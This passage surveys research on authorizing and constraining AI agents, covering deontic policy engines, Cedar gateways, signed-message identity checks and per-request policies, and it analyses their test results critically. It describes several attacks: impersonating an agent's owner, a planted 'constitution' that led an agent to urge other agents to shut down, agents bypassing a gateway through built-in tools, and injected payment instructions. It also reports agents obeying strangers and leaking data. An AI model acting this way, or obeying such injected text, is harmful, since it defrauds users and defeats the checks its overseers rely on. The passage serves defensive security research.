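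Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* counters the pure capability view by pointing out that a service often needs to know which agent acted. If 100 employees each start ten agents a day on each of three AI systems, their company runs 3,000 agents a day. If those agents share their users' credentials, the company cannot tell which one leaked a file. An agent might also combine a read right granted by one source with a write right granted by another, in a way that neither source intended. Muruaga's gateway can catch this because it keeps the session's history, but a service that sees only one of the capabilities cannot.

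No one can issue every capability in advance. Deville describes an agent that books a rental car and then has to cancel because the flight is no longer available. A right to cancel any booking would be too broad, so Deville suggests that the rental company issue a capability to cancel that one booking, valid until pickup and only for the agent that made it. This combines the two approaches by using a capability to limit the action and identity to limit who can perform it.

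The two sides partly agree. Bucci and colleagues also require each delegator to name a responsible party, and they concede that capabilities depend on secrets that a language model may give away. Karp proposes an enforcer that contains no AI and uses the secrets on the agent's behalf, much like Muruaga's gateway. The two sides still disagree about whether the bank must be able to identify everyone in the chain, or whether it is enough for Nora to be able to identify the platform.

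Passing responsibility back one link at a time works only while every party can still find the one it hired. If the bill checker's owner has disappeared, as some owners on Moltbook had, the platform has nobody to pursue. Nora could protect herself by making the platform liable for every agent it hires, directly or indirectly, which would give the platform a reason to check who they are.

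## AgenticRei and rules that impose duties

Narrowing a grant at each link limits what an agent may do with Nora's money, but it doesn't ensure that she gets the receipt she wants after every payment. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations need rules that impose duties, such as sending a receipt, and that the policy languages in common use handle these rules badly. "Deontic" refers to permission, prohibition and duty. One of the four researchers, Lalana Kagal, developed Rei. Their prototype, AgenticRei, enforces its rules on an agent's actions, whereas the original Rei left enforcement to other programs.

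AgenticRei checks each action outside the model, just before it takes effect, as several commercial tools do. The AgenticRei paper criticizes those tools because their rules can't express enough. A compliance officer who reads a regulated dataset may have to log the access within 60 seconds, which requires an obligation, and some officers may be exempt, which requires a dispensation. A company may forbid all exports of data while one of its projects permits a particular export, which requires a meta-policy to settle the conflict. The policy should also name the authority whose credentials can lift a ban, because anyone could issue a credential that describes its holder as a compliance officer.

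They also want rules that can apply to whole classes of things, as KAoS rules already could. For example, if a hospital's ontology defines a paediatric cancer record as a health record, and a health record as protected health information, a ban on reading protected health information should cover the cancer record too.

### From a tool call to a registered duty

Suppose an agent asks to install a program on a company server. AgenticRei intercepts the tool call and reduces it to a subject (the agent), an action (install) and a resource (the server). It also collects any credentials that came with the call and discards those from issuers the policy doesn't trust.

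The evaluation takes place in RDFox, a database that stores facts and infers new ones from them. RDFox holds the rules and class definitions and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny". A crash, timeout or missing rule also leads to default deny. If the policy permits the installation but requires the agent to notify the head of security, the answer includes that duty.

AgenticRei then blocks the call if it was refused and tells the agent that the call violated the policy. If the call is permitted, AgenticRei registers the duty with a deadline, lets the installation run, and adds the text of the duty to the result the agent receives. It raises an alert if the deadline passes before the duty is carried out.

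Messages between agents go through the same steps, so a rule could stop a finance assistant from sending customer records to another agent. For each decision, the log records the rule that applied, the issuers of any credentials and a hash of the policy files. Investigators can use the hash to find out which version of the rules was in force.

### The payments policy

The fullest example concerns a company's payments agent. In plain notation, with *p* for a payment, the rules are:

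- Ban: if *p* is high-value, forbid *p*.
- Approval: if the agent has a credential from the treasury, permit *p* and require a report within 15 days.
- Waiver: if the other party is exempt, release the agent from the report.
- Priorities: approval > ban, and waiver > report.

The waiver is a dispensation and the priorities are meta-policies. Together, the rules give these results:

| Payment | Treasury approval? | Exempt party? | Result |
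|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | No | No | Refused under the ban |
| High-value | Yes | No | Allowed, with a report due in 15 days |
| High-value | Yes | Yes | Allowed, no report |
| Ordinary | No | No | Refused by default |
| Ordinary | Yes | No | Allowed, with a report due in 15 days |

The results for ordinary payments are probably unintended. No printed rule permits an ordinary payment without treasury approval, so default deny would stop the agent from buying even stationery without it. Joshi and colleagues may have left that permission out for brevity. They also describe the report as a duty above a certain threshold, but the printed rule requires one for every approved payment. Both problems are easy to fix, but they suggest that such policies are hard to get right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing them takes expertise in both governance and logic. Rei also lacks a tool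 for checking a policy before anyone uses it.

The law in the example does not fit well because it concerns cash. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks and some other businesses file Currency Transaction Reports. A bank files one when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. An agent that sends electronic payments handles no cash, so its payments would not normally trigger the report. The example still works with a company's own rule, such as telling the auditor about every large transfer, but it is poor evidence that this law requires what AgenticRei offers.

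### Can XACML, Rego and Cedar do the same?

Joshi and colleagues summarize XACML, Rego and Cedar as covering only permissions and prohibitions. XACML is a standard from the industry body OASIS. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source decision point, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar.

The description is wrong for XACML, as the paper concedes in its discussion of earlier work. An XACML policy can attach obligations to a decision, and OASIS requires the enforcement point to deny access unless it understands and can carry out all of them. In the standard's model, the enforcement point carries out the obligations before it grants access. This is stricter than AgenticRei, which allows the action and then relies on the agent to do its duty.

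XACML is weaker on duties that take time. The standard defines no particular obligations, so the policy writer and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on what "notify security" means. The decision point's involvement ends when it returns its answer. A reply on the standard's mailing list, in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, points out that the decision point cannot detect that an enforcement point was unable to comply. Some other system would have to track a report due in 15 days.

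Rego can return structured data instead of a yes or no. A Rego policy could permit a payment and return a list of duties with their deadlines, omitting the report if the other party is exempt. Other software would have to act on the list, but AgenticRei also tracks deadlines in a component separate from its rule engine. A company could build a similar component for Rego.

A single Cedar rule can cover several types of record, although Joshi and colleagues also argue that a Cedar author must write a condition for each type or maintain a separate list. The rule can test whether a resource belongs to a group, and groups can be nested. If a hospital puts treatment plans under health records, and health records under protected health information, one prohibition covers them all. An ontology can support richer reasoning, such as inferring a record's class from its properties, but the health example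 needs only declared subclasses. In both systems, somebody has to put a new kind of record in the right place or the prohibition won't cover it.

Cedar and Rei differ more substantially in how they resolve conflicts. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the ban itself has to include the treasury's exception by forbidding high-value payments unless the treasury has approved them. This produces the same decisions as Rei, but whoever writes the ban has to know about every exception. Rei's priorities let the treasury write its exception as a separate rule, provided that someone with authority over both rules ranks them.

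| | XACML | Rego | Cedar | AgenticRei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty attached to a permission | Yes, for the enforcement point | As data for other software to interpret | No | Yes, for the agent |
| Tracking until discharge | No | No | No | Yes, by deadline |
| Conflicting rules | A combining method for each group of rules | Whatever logic the author writes | Prohibition wins | Named priorities between rules |
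| Classes | By matching attributes | Whatever logic the author writes | Nested groups | Ontology |

Developers have also extended Cedar through annotations, which are notes on a rule that other software interprets. *OpenKedge* (2026) uses them to refer an action to a person. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, use them to hold a call for approval, filter records or mask part of a response. Redpanda, where they work, has built a commercial version. In their main comparison, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, in 57.6% of trials without their system and 0.2% with it. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Like Rei, the rule language in *Agentproof* (2026) can express duties with deadlines, by requiring one step to follow another within a set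 number of steps.

None of the three languages has a built-in way to represent a duty that stays open until somebody fulfils it or a dispensation cancels it. Organisations can build this around XACML or Rego, but each would have to define its own format, and one company's system might not be able to process another's duties. Rei's advantage is a shared vocabulary for these duties, which matters most when agents work across organisations.

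### A deployed product

AWS sells a service that controls agents with Cedar, which became generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agents and their tools denies calls by default once a customer attaches a policy. It also hides from the model any tools that the policy would always refuse. The gateway can't check calls that don't go through it.

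AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a sample rule that lets a shop's agent give a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The rule can therefore check only that the model entered 50 or more, and another part of the shop's software has to check that the customer ordered that many.

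Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't limit a running total. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. For example, a rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved, within the past hour, the sale of the same number of shares of the same stock.

Running totals are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time, so it allows all three. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests instead makes it refuse the third.

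Dogwood comes closer to handling duties, but its rules can only check past events, and rules about what must eventually happen are still on its roadmap. For Nora, a Dogwood rule could probably refuse the next payment until the agent had sent a receipt for the previous one, but it could not enforce a receipt for the agent's last payment. A rule also cannot enforce a 15-day report, because it can look back no more than 24 hours. The history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session clears the history. The mathematical analysis that AWS offers for ordinary Cedar policies is not available for rules about history.

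### Who carries out the duty?

Joshi and colleagues measured only speed. On one computer, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds to check a request and look up any duty. The rule engine took under a millisecond of that, and communication between programs took the rest. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that Cedar typically makes a decision in under a millisecond, but it is unclear whether that figure includes communication between programs. Either delay is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next action. Joshi and colleagues give no timings for larger policies.

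AgenticRei's developers did not attack the system or ask administrators to write rules for it. In their view, AgentDojo and similar benchmarks test whether a model resists manipulation, which is not AgenticRei's job. But Muruaga's method of inserting the attacker's tool calls directly would work as a test of AgenticRei too. The prototype only simulates the credential check. It compares the issuer's name with the names in the policy but does not verify a signature, so a forged credential naming the treasury as issuer would lift the ban.

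Duties are the weakest part of AgenticRei. The agent receives the text of a duty after it has made the payment, and an agent that loses track of the duty or follows an attacker's instructions may never file the report. AgenticRei guarantees that it will register the duty and detect a missed deadline. Joshi and colleagues reply that organisations and courts also rely on deadlines and audits. That reply is reasonable for a late report, but detecting a missed deadline is of little use if the duty was to warn someone before harm occurred.

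AgenticRei also needs evidence that the agent has fulfilled its duty. Joshi and colleagues plan to have the recipient sign a confirmation, which the system would store with the duty. For example, the head of security's software would confirm that a notification had arrived, so the evidence would not depend on the agent's own report, although it would not show that the notification was accurate.

Some duties don't have to depend on the agent. Lee and Lee (2026) tested this in *Subjects, Not Authors* with trade documents at the Korea Trade Network. They worked in a dataspace, where organisations share data under negotiated agreements that software enforces. One agreement let an agent query certificates of origin but imposed a duty to remove the names of the exporter, the producer and the consignee, who receives the goods.

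When the duty appeared only in the model's instructions, protected names reached the model in all 105 test cases, because nothing removed them from the tool's response. When a gateway enforced the duty with a filter, no names reached the model in those cases. The filter failed in all seven measurable cases where the protected value was outside the named fields, for example in free text. Real trade documents often contain free-text remarks and scans, so they are harder to filter than the 105 test cases.

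Lee and Lee also ran nine model configurations. A protected value appeared in 56 of 219 answers to adversarial requests without the filter and in none with it. In a separate study without the filter, 27 of 52 leaks were refusals that quoted the name while declining to reveal it, so a model can break a duty even when it refuses the request.

These results support assigning a duty to the enforcement point whenever ordinary software can perform it. For example, Nora's bank could send her receipt without involving the agent. A duty that takes judgement, such as explaining an unusual payment, still needs an agent or a person, and a policy system can probably do no more than track whether it is done by its deadline.

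### When limits loosen one step at a time

A policy can also fail because somebody changes it. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep", drawing on an account of AI in financial services. A firm introduces an agent as a cautious pilot, then removes confirmation steps and raises limits one at a time. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but only the supervision designed for a pilot. Nora could do the same by raising her 200-euro limit to 250 for a winter bill, then to 400 for a repair, and never lowering it.

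The AgenticRei paper argues that the limit for high-value payments is part of the policy, so raising it leaves a trace in the log. This is only partly true of the paper's example, because the printed rules contain no amount. The component that intercepts the call labels a payment as high-value before the rule engine receives it, so a programmer could raise the limit by changing the labelling, without editing a rule. The hash in the log can show that the policy files changed, but not whether the person who changed them was authorized to do so.

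Joshi and colleagues leave that right to future work. They want a procedure that would let a lower authority add rules without overriding those of a higher one. Millstone and colleagues have a version of this. The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only narrow those limits. They prove that this holds if the system identifies agents correctly and certain other conditions are met.

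The owner can still loosen the upper limit by mistake. In an AWS example, an administrator limits the exception for limited-edition products to orders of more than 200. The edit looks stricter, but it newly allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items. AWS's analysis tool compares the old and new policies mathematically and reports the new one as more permissive. The report would help a reviewer, but someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable.

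### May an agent write its own rules?

Deciding who may change the rules is harder when an agent drafts the change. Lee and Lee examined four systems in which language models generate policies or data definitions, and none had a step for authorising the result for use. They propose that an agent may be a subject of policy but "never an author of it". By "author" they mean whoever makes a rule binding, so an agent may still write a draft.

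In their design, a person approves the draft, and a separate service issues a single-use approval tied to the hash of that exact text. Nobody can publish a rule without this approval, and agents have no access to the service. An agent therefore cannot publish a rule itself, but it can still influence the person who approves the draft. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a column name that the agent reads while drafting, and a busy reviewer might approve the result.

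The most troubling drafts change what a rule covers without changing its wording. Lee and Lee sort the fields of a certificate into public facts, commercial quantities and identities. Suppose an agent proposes moving "consignee" from identities to public facts. This could look like a corrected label to a reviewer, but the rule that protects identities would no longer cover the consignee.

To measure the effect, Lee and Lee fixed 90 edits in advance and evaluated each on 344,512 possible requests. Of these edits, 75 changed what agents could access or weakened a duty. The researchers then tried automatic checks that flag risky edits for closer review:

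| What the edit changed | Edits with an effect | Missed by a narrow check of the rules | Missed by a broad check of the rules | Missed by a broad check of rules and classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the rules | 69 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a field's classification | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The narrow check looked for listed changes, such as deleting a prohibition, so it missed edits that weakened a prohibition without deleting it. The broad check flagged anything that might relax a rule, including all 15 edits that had no effect. A check that reads only the rules cannot detect a change of classification, and reclassifying one identity field as public made the policy allow 80 requests it had previously refused.

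Lee and Lee constructed the edits themselves, so the figures don't show how often such changes occur in practice. They also didn't test whether a person would recognise a flagged reclassification as dangerous. Their point still applies to AgenticRei, where extending the ontology updates the policy. Joshi and colleagues present this as a convenience, but moving genetic test results out of protected health information would also lift the ban on reading them, and a tool that compares two versions of the rules would find no difference.

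Human review also takes staff. Suppose 500 companies each submit a draft every five weeks, or 100 drafts a week. If five are first publications, which always need close review, and the check flags 71% of the rest, reviewers have about 72 drafts to read. Three reviewers who can each handle 20 a week would get through only 60, so the backlog would keep growing. In Lee and Lee's simulations, a central team needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 companies. But the 71% comes from an earlier set of test drafts, about three-quarters of which were attacks. Lee and Lee estimate that the check would flag 2.8% if 99% of drafts were harmless and few of those changed a classification. At that rate, the same three reviewers would have about eight drafts a week.

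*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and lets agents write most of the policy. It is intended for settings like hospitals that share medical records, where the rules change constantly and can themselves be private. For instance, a rule that requires proof of a patient's consent to the use of a cancer file reveals that the patient has cancer. Agents therefore send policy statements only to those who need them, and before acting, an agent must show that the statements it holds justify the action. The paper proves that nobody can later refute a valid justification by adding new statements.

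The agents in JustAct include people and institutions as well as software, so a statement may come from a patient who is entitled to make it. JustAct also limits what statements can achieve by requiring every justification to rest on agreements that all the agents share. Esterhuyse and colleagues expect a committee to draw up those agreements beforehand and seldom revise them.

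## aiAuthZ and a test of identity combined with policy

An agent cannot enforce a rule that only its owner may read its mailbox unless it can tell who its owner is. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 AI researchers spent two weeks early that year trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to a Discord chat server. It could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Its owner had set it up and controlled it, but other people could also write to it. The paper presents 11 cases, which show that agents can fail in these conditions but not how often they do.

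Many of the failures began when an agent obeyed someone other than its owner. One agent gave a researcher the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number included.

In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was not Chris's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, so it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Storing Chris's permanent ID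 in the agent's instructions would have helped on Discord, but email and other services would have needed their own checks.

The most elaborate attack used a "constitution" for the Discord server. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write the document and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent unprompted.

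*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) classifies seven of the 11 cases as failures of identity or authorization, two as exhaustion of resources and two as problems that authorization cannot solve. Two of these classifications look wrong. In one case, an agent wiped its own email set-up. Kodathala treats this as an action its owner was entitled to take, but Shapira and colleagues report that somebody else requested it without the owner's knowledge. The other case, which Kodathala labels "cross-agent propagation" and counts among the seven, was mostly one agent helping another to download research papers. Correcting both classifications leaves the number of identity or authorization failures at seven.

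### From a signed message to a decision

Kodathala's remedy, released in July 2026, is a gateway called aiAuthZ. Before a tool call takes effect, the gateway identifies the person behind it and checks whether that person is allowed to make it. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so the agent cannot read or change the rules. Each user has a secret key and a role (owner, member, guest or system).

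Suppose Nora uses aiAuthZ and tells her household agent to pay the electricity bill. Her phone first computes a signature for the message:

*s* = HMAC(*k*, user, session, *H*(message), nonce, time)

Here *k* is Nora's secret key, *H* is a hash function and the nonce is a random number that she uses only once. HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with data to compute a short code that nobody can produce without the key.

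The gateway has a copy of Nora's key, so it can compute the same code and compare the two. It also checks that the message's time is within 300 seconds of its own clock and that the nonce is new. If a thief copied the message and sent it again within five minutes, the gateway would detect the repeated nonce, and after that the message would be too old. Changing "electricity" to "roofer" would change the hash, so the signature would no longer match.

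The first message that passes these checks ties the session to Nora, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Each message that passes also gets an identifier that expires after a while. The agent has to attach the latest identifier to every tool call, so its authority comes from something Nora recently sent and not from other text the model has read. A neighbour who writes to the agent in their own session and claims to have Nora's approval is still only a guest.

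The gateway then applies the policy in three steps:

- Role: may someone with this role use this tool? By default, only owners may use tools that run commands, handle files or send email.
- Arguments: are the file path, web address, recipient and amount of data within the limits?
- Rate: has the workspace, the group of users that shares the policy, used this tool too often? Only permitted calls count, so an attacker can't use up the quota with requests that the gateway refuses.

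This would have stopped the false Chris, who did not have Chris's key. It would also have made the agents harder to use, because ordinary Discord messages and emails carry no such signature. Everyone who wanted an agent to act would have needed a key and signing software.

Signing each message also suits unattended work by an agent poorly. The delegation token that Nora signed in January would let her agent pay bills until the end of March, but under aiAuthZ the agent needs a recent message from her. Scheduled tasks could run under the system role, which Kodathala provides for automated identities, but then no person's message would authorize the payment, and Nora would depend on the rules for that role.

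### Keys and tools on the wrong machine

Kodathala assumes that users' keys stay secret. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, can by default access all the files and credentials there. An agent with that access could find Nora's key and sign messages in her name. She would be safer signing on her phone, if the agent couldn't access it.

An agent can also bypass the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies. A checking program looks for overlapping tools in the agent's settings. A restricted network makes the gateway the agent's only route to the outside. The strongest remedy, a credential broker, keeps passwords on the gateway and adds them to a call only after the gateway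 has approved it, so an agent that bypassed the gateway would have no password to use unless it found one elsewhere.

### A log that shows tampering

The gateway records every decision in a chained log. If *r*ᵢ is the content of the *i*-th entry, the gateway stores with it the hash

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ)

Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. If somebody changes entry 57 from "refused" to "allowed", its hash no longer matches the stored one. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 58, so every later hash in the log would have to be recomputed too.

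Someone with full control of the database could recompute the whole chain. To detect this, the operator has to periodically store the latest hash elsewhere, for example in a storage service that does not allow changes. The gateway can delete the text of old messages without breaking the chain, because the entries contain only hashes of that text.

The log is weaker evidence against the operator. The gateway holds a copy of Nora's key and could have signed a message itself, so the log could not prove to a court that she sent it. Kodathala acknowledges this and suggests public-key signatures, like the one on Nora's delegation token, for users who need such proof.

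### Fifteen models and one fixed caller

For the main test, Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos* and tried them on 15 language models. Each model faced each attack five times, with different amounts of randomness in its answers. Kodathala counted an attack as refused only if the model avoided the harmful tool call in all five runs.

Among the 14 models that completed the test, refusal rates ranged from 100% for Claude Fable 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios and refused one. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused half of the scenarios. Altogether, the models made a harmful call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario. The gateway blocked the call in all 44 and took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

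The refusal figures make the models look less reliable than they would be on a single attempt. If a model makes the harmful call with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in five is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

With *p* = 0.1, this is 41%. Counting the worst of five runs makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but it does not show how often a single attempt would succeed.

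The gateway's perfect score follows almost directly from the set-up. Kodathala told the gateway that the caller was not the owner, and each scenario needed an owner-only tool. The role check therefore refused every harmful call, whatever the attacker had written. Kodathala concedes that this part of the result "is immediate" but says its value is that the outcome was the same for every model.

In a second experiment, Kodathala buried an instruction to send data out in a harmless log and gradually lengthened the log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long but tried to send the data at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Five models made 12 attempts in all, and the gateway blocked every one. The log's length made no difference to the gateway because it never read the log.

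Neither experiment tested whether an attacker could pass as the owner, because Kodathala set the caller's role in advance. The main test also contained no legitimate requests, so a gateway that refused everything would have scored as well. Kodathala's software tests cover forged signatures and reused nonces, but these are a developer's checks of specific functions. A stronger test would mix requests from the owner and an attacker for the same tools, and let the attacker try to steal a key or take over a session.

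*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a similar zero result for the Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. In a public contest, participants made 879 attempts at the hardest level to get money out of an AI banking agent, and all failed. The agent's passport at that level granted no right to make payments. In a later paper, Uchibeke calls this zero "structural rather than empirical", a description that also fits Kodathala's result.

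### What identity adds to rules about arguments

To separate the effects of identity and policy, Kodathala compared three configurations on nine of the 11 cases, leaving out the two that authorization could not address.

| Configuration | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Signed messages, roles, argument rules and rate limits | 9 of 9 |
| Argument rules without user identity | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens without argument rules | 0 of 9 |

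In the five cases that argument rules missed, the attacker used a tool in a way that would have been fine for the owner. For example, the owner might tell the agent to run a command that lists its files, and a stranger might request the same command with the same arguments. A rule that checks only the command and its arguments must allow both requests or refuse both. With signed messages, the gateway can allow the owner's request and refuse the stranger's.

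This argument is sound and matches what happened to the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. The numbers are less reliable because Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the Open Agent Passport for the second configuration and the Agent Identity Protocol for the third, instead of running the original software.

The simplification matters most for the delegation tokens. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the real protocol, in which a token can list the tools an agent may use, cap the spending it authorizes and carry more complex conditions. Prakash gave an agent a token for a search tool and had it try to send email, and the protocol rejected all 100 attempts. With narrow enough tokens, it would probably have blocked some of Kodathala's nine cases too. Kodathala attributes the zero to a "scope mismatch rather than a defect", since such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine.

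The argument-only version is closer to its original, because the Open Agent Passport identifies the agent, not the person behind each message. But the real passport also lists the agent's capabilities and can limit how often it acts. An owner could run two agents, one with broad rights for private use and one with few rights for everyone else. That might stop several of the five attacks without a signature on every message, if strangers could not reach the private agent.

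Kodathala also left out a useful fourth configuration, signed messages and roles without argument rules. Argument rules alone blocked four cases, and the full system blocked nine. Identity and roles were therefore needed for at least the other five, but they might have blocked all nine by themselves, so the comparison does not show whether argument rules were also needed.

The comparison tests what the rules would do with a harmful call but doesn't measure how often a model would make one. When Kodathala ran six models on reconstructions of the nine cases, they attempted the harmful call in only seven of the 54 combinations of model and case, and the gateway blocked all seven. In three of the cases, no model attempted the call.

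### When the injected text has the user's authority

AgentDojo's banking tasks test a different kind of attack, prompt injection against an agent whose user is genuine and entitled to make payments. Kodathala ran 20 combinations of task and attack on each of two models under three set-ups: no defence, aiAuthZ, and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. For this test, aiAuthZ had a list of known payees.

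| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway could not lower the attack success rate, because both models resisted every attack without it. It did block seven harmful calls, including payments to the attacker and two attempts to change the user's password. Kodathala does not explain why the models made such calls if no attack succeeded without the gateway. The calls may have come from different runs, or they may not have met all of the benchmark's criteria for a successful attack.

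Utility without attacks fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the gateway refused one legitimate payment to a new payee. If one refusal lowered utility by 20 percentage points, the figure must be based on only five tasks. The attack results are also imprecise, since with no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Fable 5 completed none of the user's tasks under attack, with or without a defence, so an attacker who could not steal money could still have stopped it from doing useful work.

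Signed messages didn't help in this test. The identity check passed because the user had really sent the request and the injected text took effect in the user's own session. The payee list stopped the payments, and Kodathala says any policy system with the same list would have done so. A payee list can't stop a password change, so another rule must have blocked the two password-change calls.

Uchibeke's later paper, *APort Vault* (2026), provides much stronger evidence about payee lists. It took 4,371 attacks that people had written for the banking contest and replayed them on 14 models, with and without the passport check. At three of the contest's five levels, the policy allowed payments to some recipients but not others. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 trials at these levels sent money to a forbidden recipient. With it, none of 69,297 did, although 25,370 of them included a payment to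 a permitted recipient. This zero is more informative than the one at the hardest level because the check was letting other payments through.

One trick accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. The attacker faked output from the bank's verification tool to make it appear that the tool had approved the payee. The trick worked on seven of the models, but the passport check used only the actual payee. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check. The replay contained no legitimate customers' requests, so it does not measure how often the check would wrongly refuse a payment.

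At the strictest of the contest's three levels, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of trials without the check, nearly always to the one approved recipient. Uchibeke points out that a payee list shows where the money went but not whether the person asking was entitled to have it sent. With only such a list, a stranger could make Nora's agent pay her rent twice.

For Nora, the two checks would work like this:

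| What happens | Signed message | List of account numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour tells the agent to pay the neighbour | Stops it | Stops it |
| A neighbour tells the agent to pay Nora's rent again | Stops it | Allows it |
| Nora tells the agent to pay a bill, and a forged one names the thief's account | Allows it | Stops it |
| Nora tells the agent to pay a bill, and a forged one overstates the amount | Allows it | Allows it |

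The last payment needs a different check, such as comparing the bill with her meter readings.

### When the owner sets off the attack

The constitution attack could also succeed through a signed message. Kodathala lists it among the attacks that aiAuthZ blocks, which is right if someone other than the owner tells the agent to follow the document. But the agent had saved the link in its memory, which aiAuthZ does not control. If Chris later sent a signed message telling the agent to check its notes and do whatever was due that day, the agent might read the attacker's "holiday" and act on it with Chris's full authority. Shapira and colleagues expect such problems to persist even with an authentication layer, because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

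Kodathala acknowledges that only the active user's limits constrain such an attack. The owner has the widest permissions under the default policy, so identity gives the least protection when the owner is the active user, which is also when the agent can do the most damage. Chris could reduce the risk by using a second account with a member's role for everyday requests and signing as the owner only for work that needs the owner's permissions.

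## Who writes the policy, and how well it stops injected instructions

A gateway can only enforce the rules it has. Nora could write rules for her three payees by hand, but not for everything she might ask an agent to do in a year. Loose rules let attacks through, while strict ones also block ordinary work. In Kodathala's banking test, for example, the payee list stopped a genuine payment to a new payee.

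A person can write one set of rules for a whole application, a language model can write new rules for every request, or a compiler can translate a company's written policy into rules. Researchers have tested all three approaches on AgentDojo, though seldom with the same model and attacks.

### A new policy for every request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request before the agent uses any tool. The model reads the request and the list of available tools, then specifies which tools the agent may use and which argument values are allowed. Ordinary software checks every tool call against this policy.

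Suppose Nora writes, "Pay this month's electricity bill, up to 200 euros, to account 4417." The model might produce these rules:

| Permitted tool | Limits on its arguments |
|---|---|
| Read email | The sender is the electricity company |
| Make a payment | The recipient is account 4417 and the amount is at most 200 euros |

The agent reads the forged bill and tries to pay 190 euros to the thief's account. The software refuses the call because the account number is not 4417. It also refuses to forward Nora's bank statements, because sending email is not on the list of allowed actions. Her standing payment grant could not stop the agent from forwarding them.

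But people seldom quote account numbers. If Nora writes only "Pay the electricity bill that came today", the model has no number to put in the rule. Progent checks only the arguments that a rule lists, as Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. A rule that limits the amount but not the recipient therefore lets the agent pay anyone.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports this weakness in a test of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of 288 attacks, 16 succeeded, all during tasks in which the user had not given the recipient's account number. Twelve of these occurred during two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a named file. The other four occurred during requests to refund somebody in the transaction history.

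Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, report better results. According to Yu and colleagues, the second version of the Progent paper gives an attack success rate of 39.9% without a defence, 1.0% with generated policies and 0% with human-written policies. Generated policies lowered utility by about three percentage points. Shi and colleagues excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it, which would mislead a person too.

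Progent can also revise its policy after the agent has read something. This helps when a task takes an unexpected turn, but it gives an attacker a chance to influence the rules. In 8 of 80 sessions with a forged notice from a landlord, Fei and colleagues found that such a revision added permission to pay the account in the notice.

### Compiling a written policy

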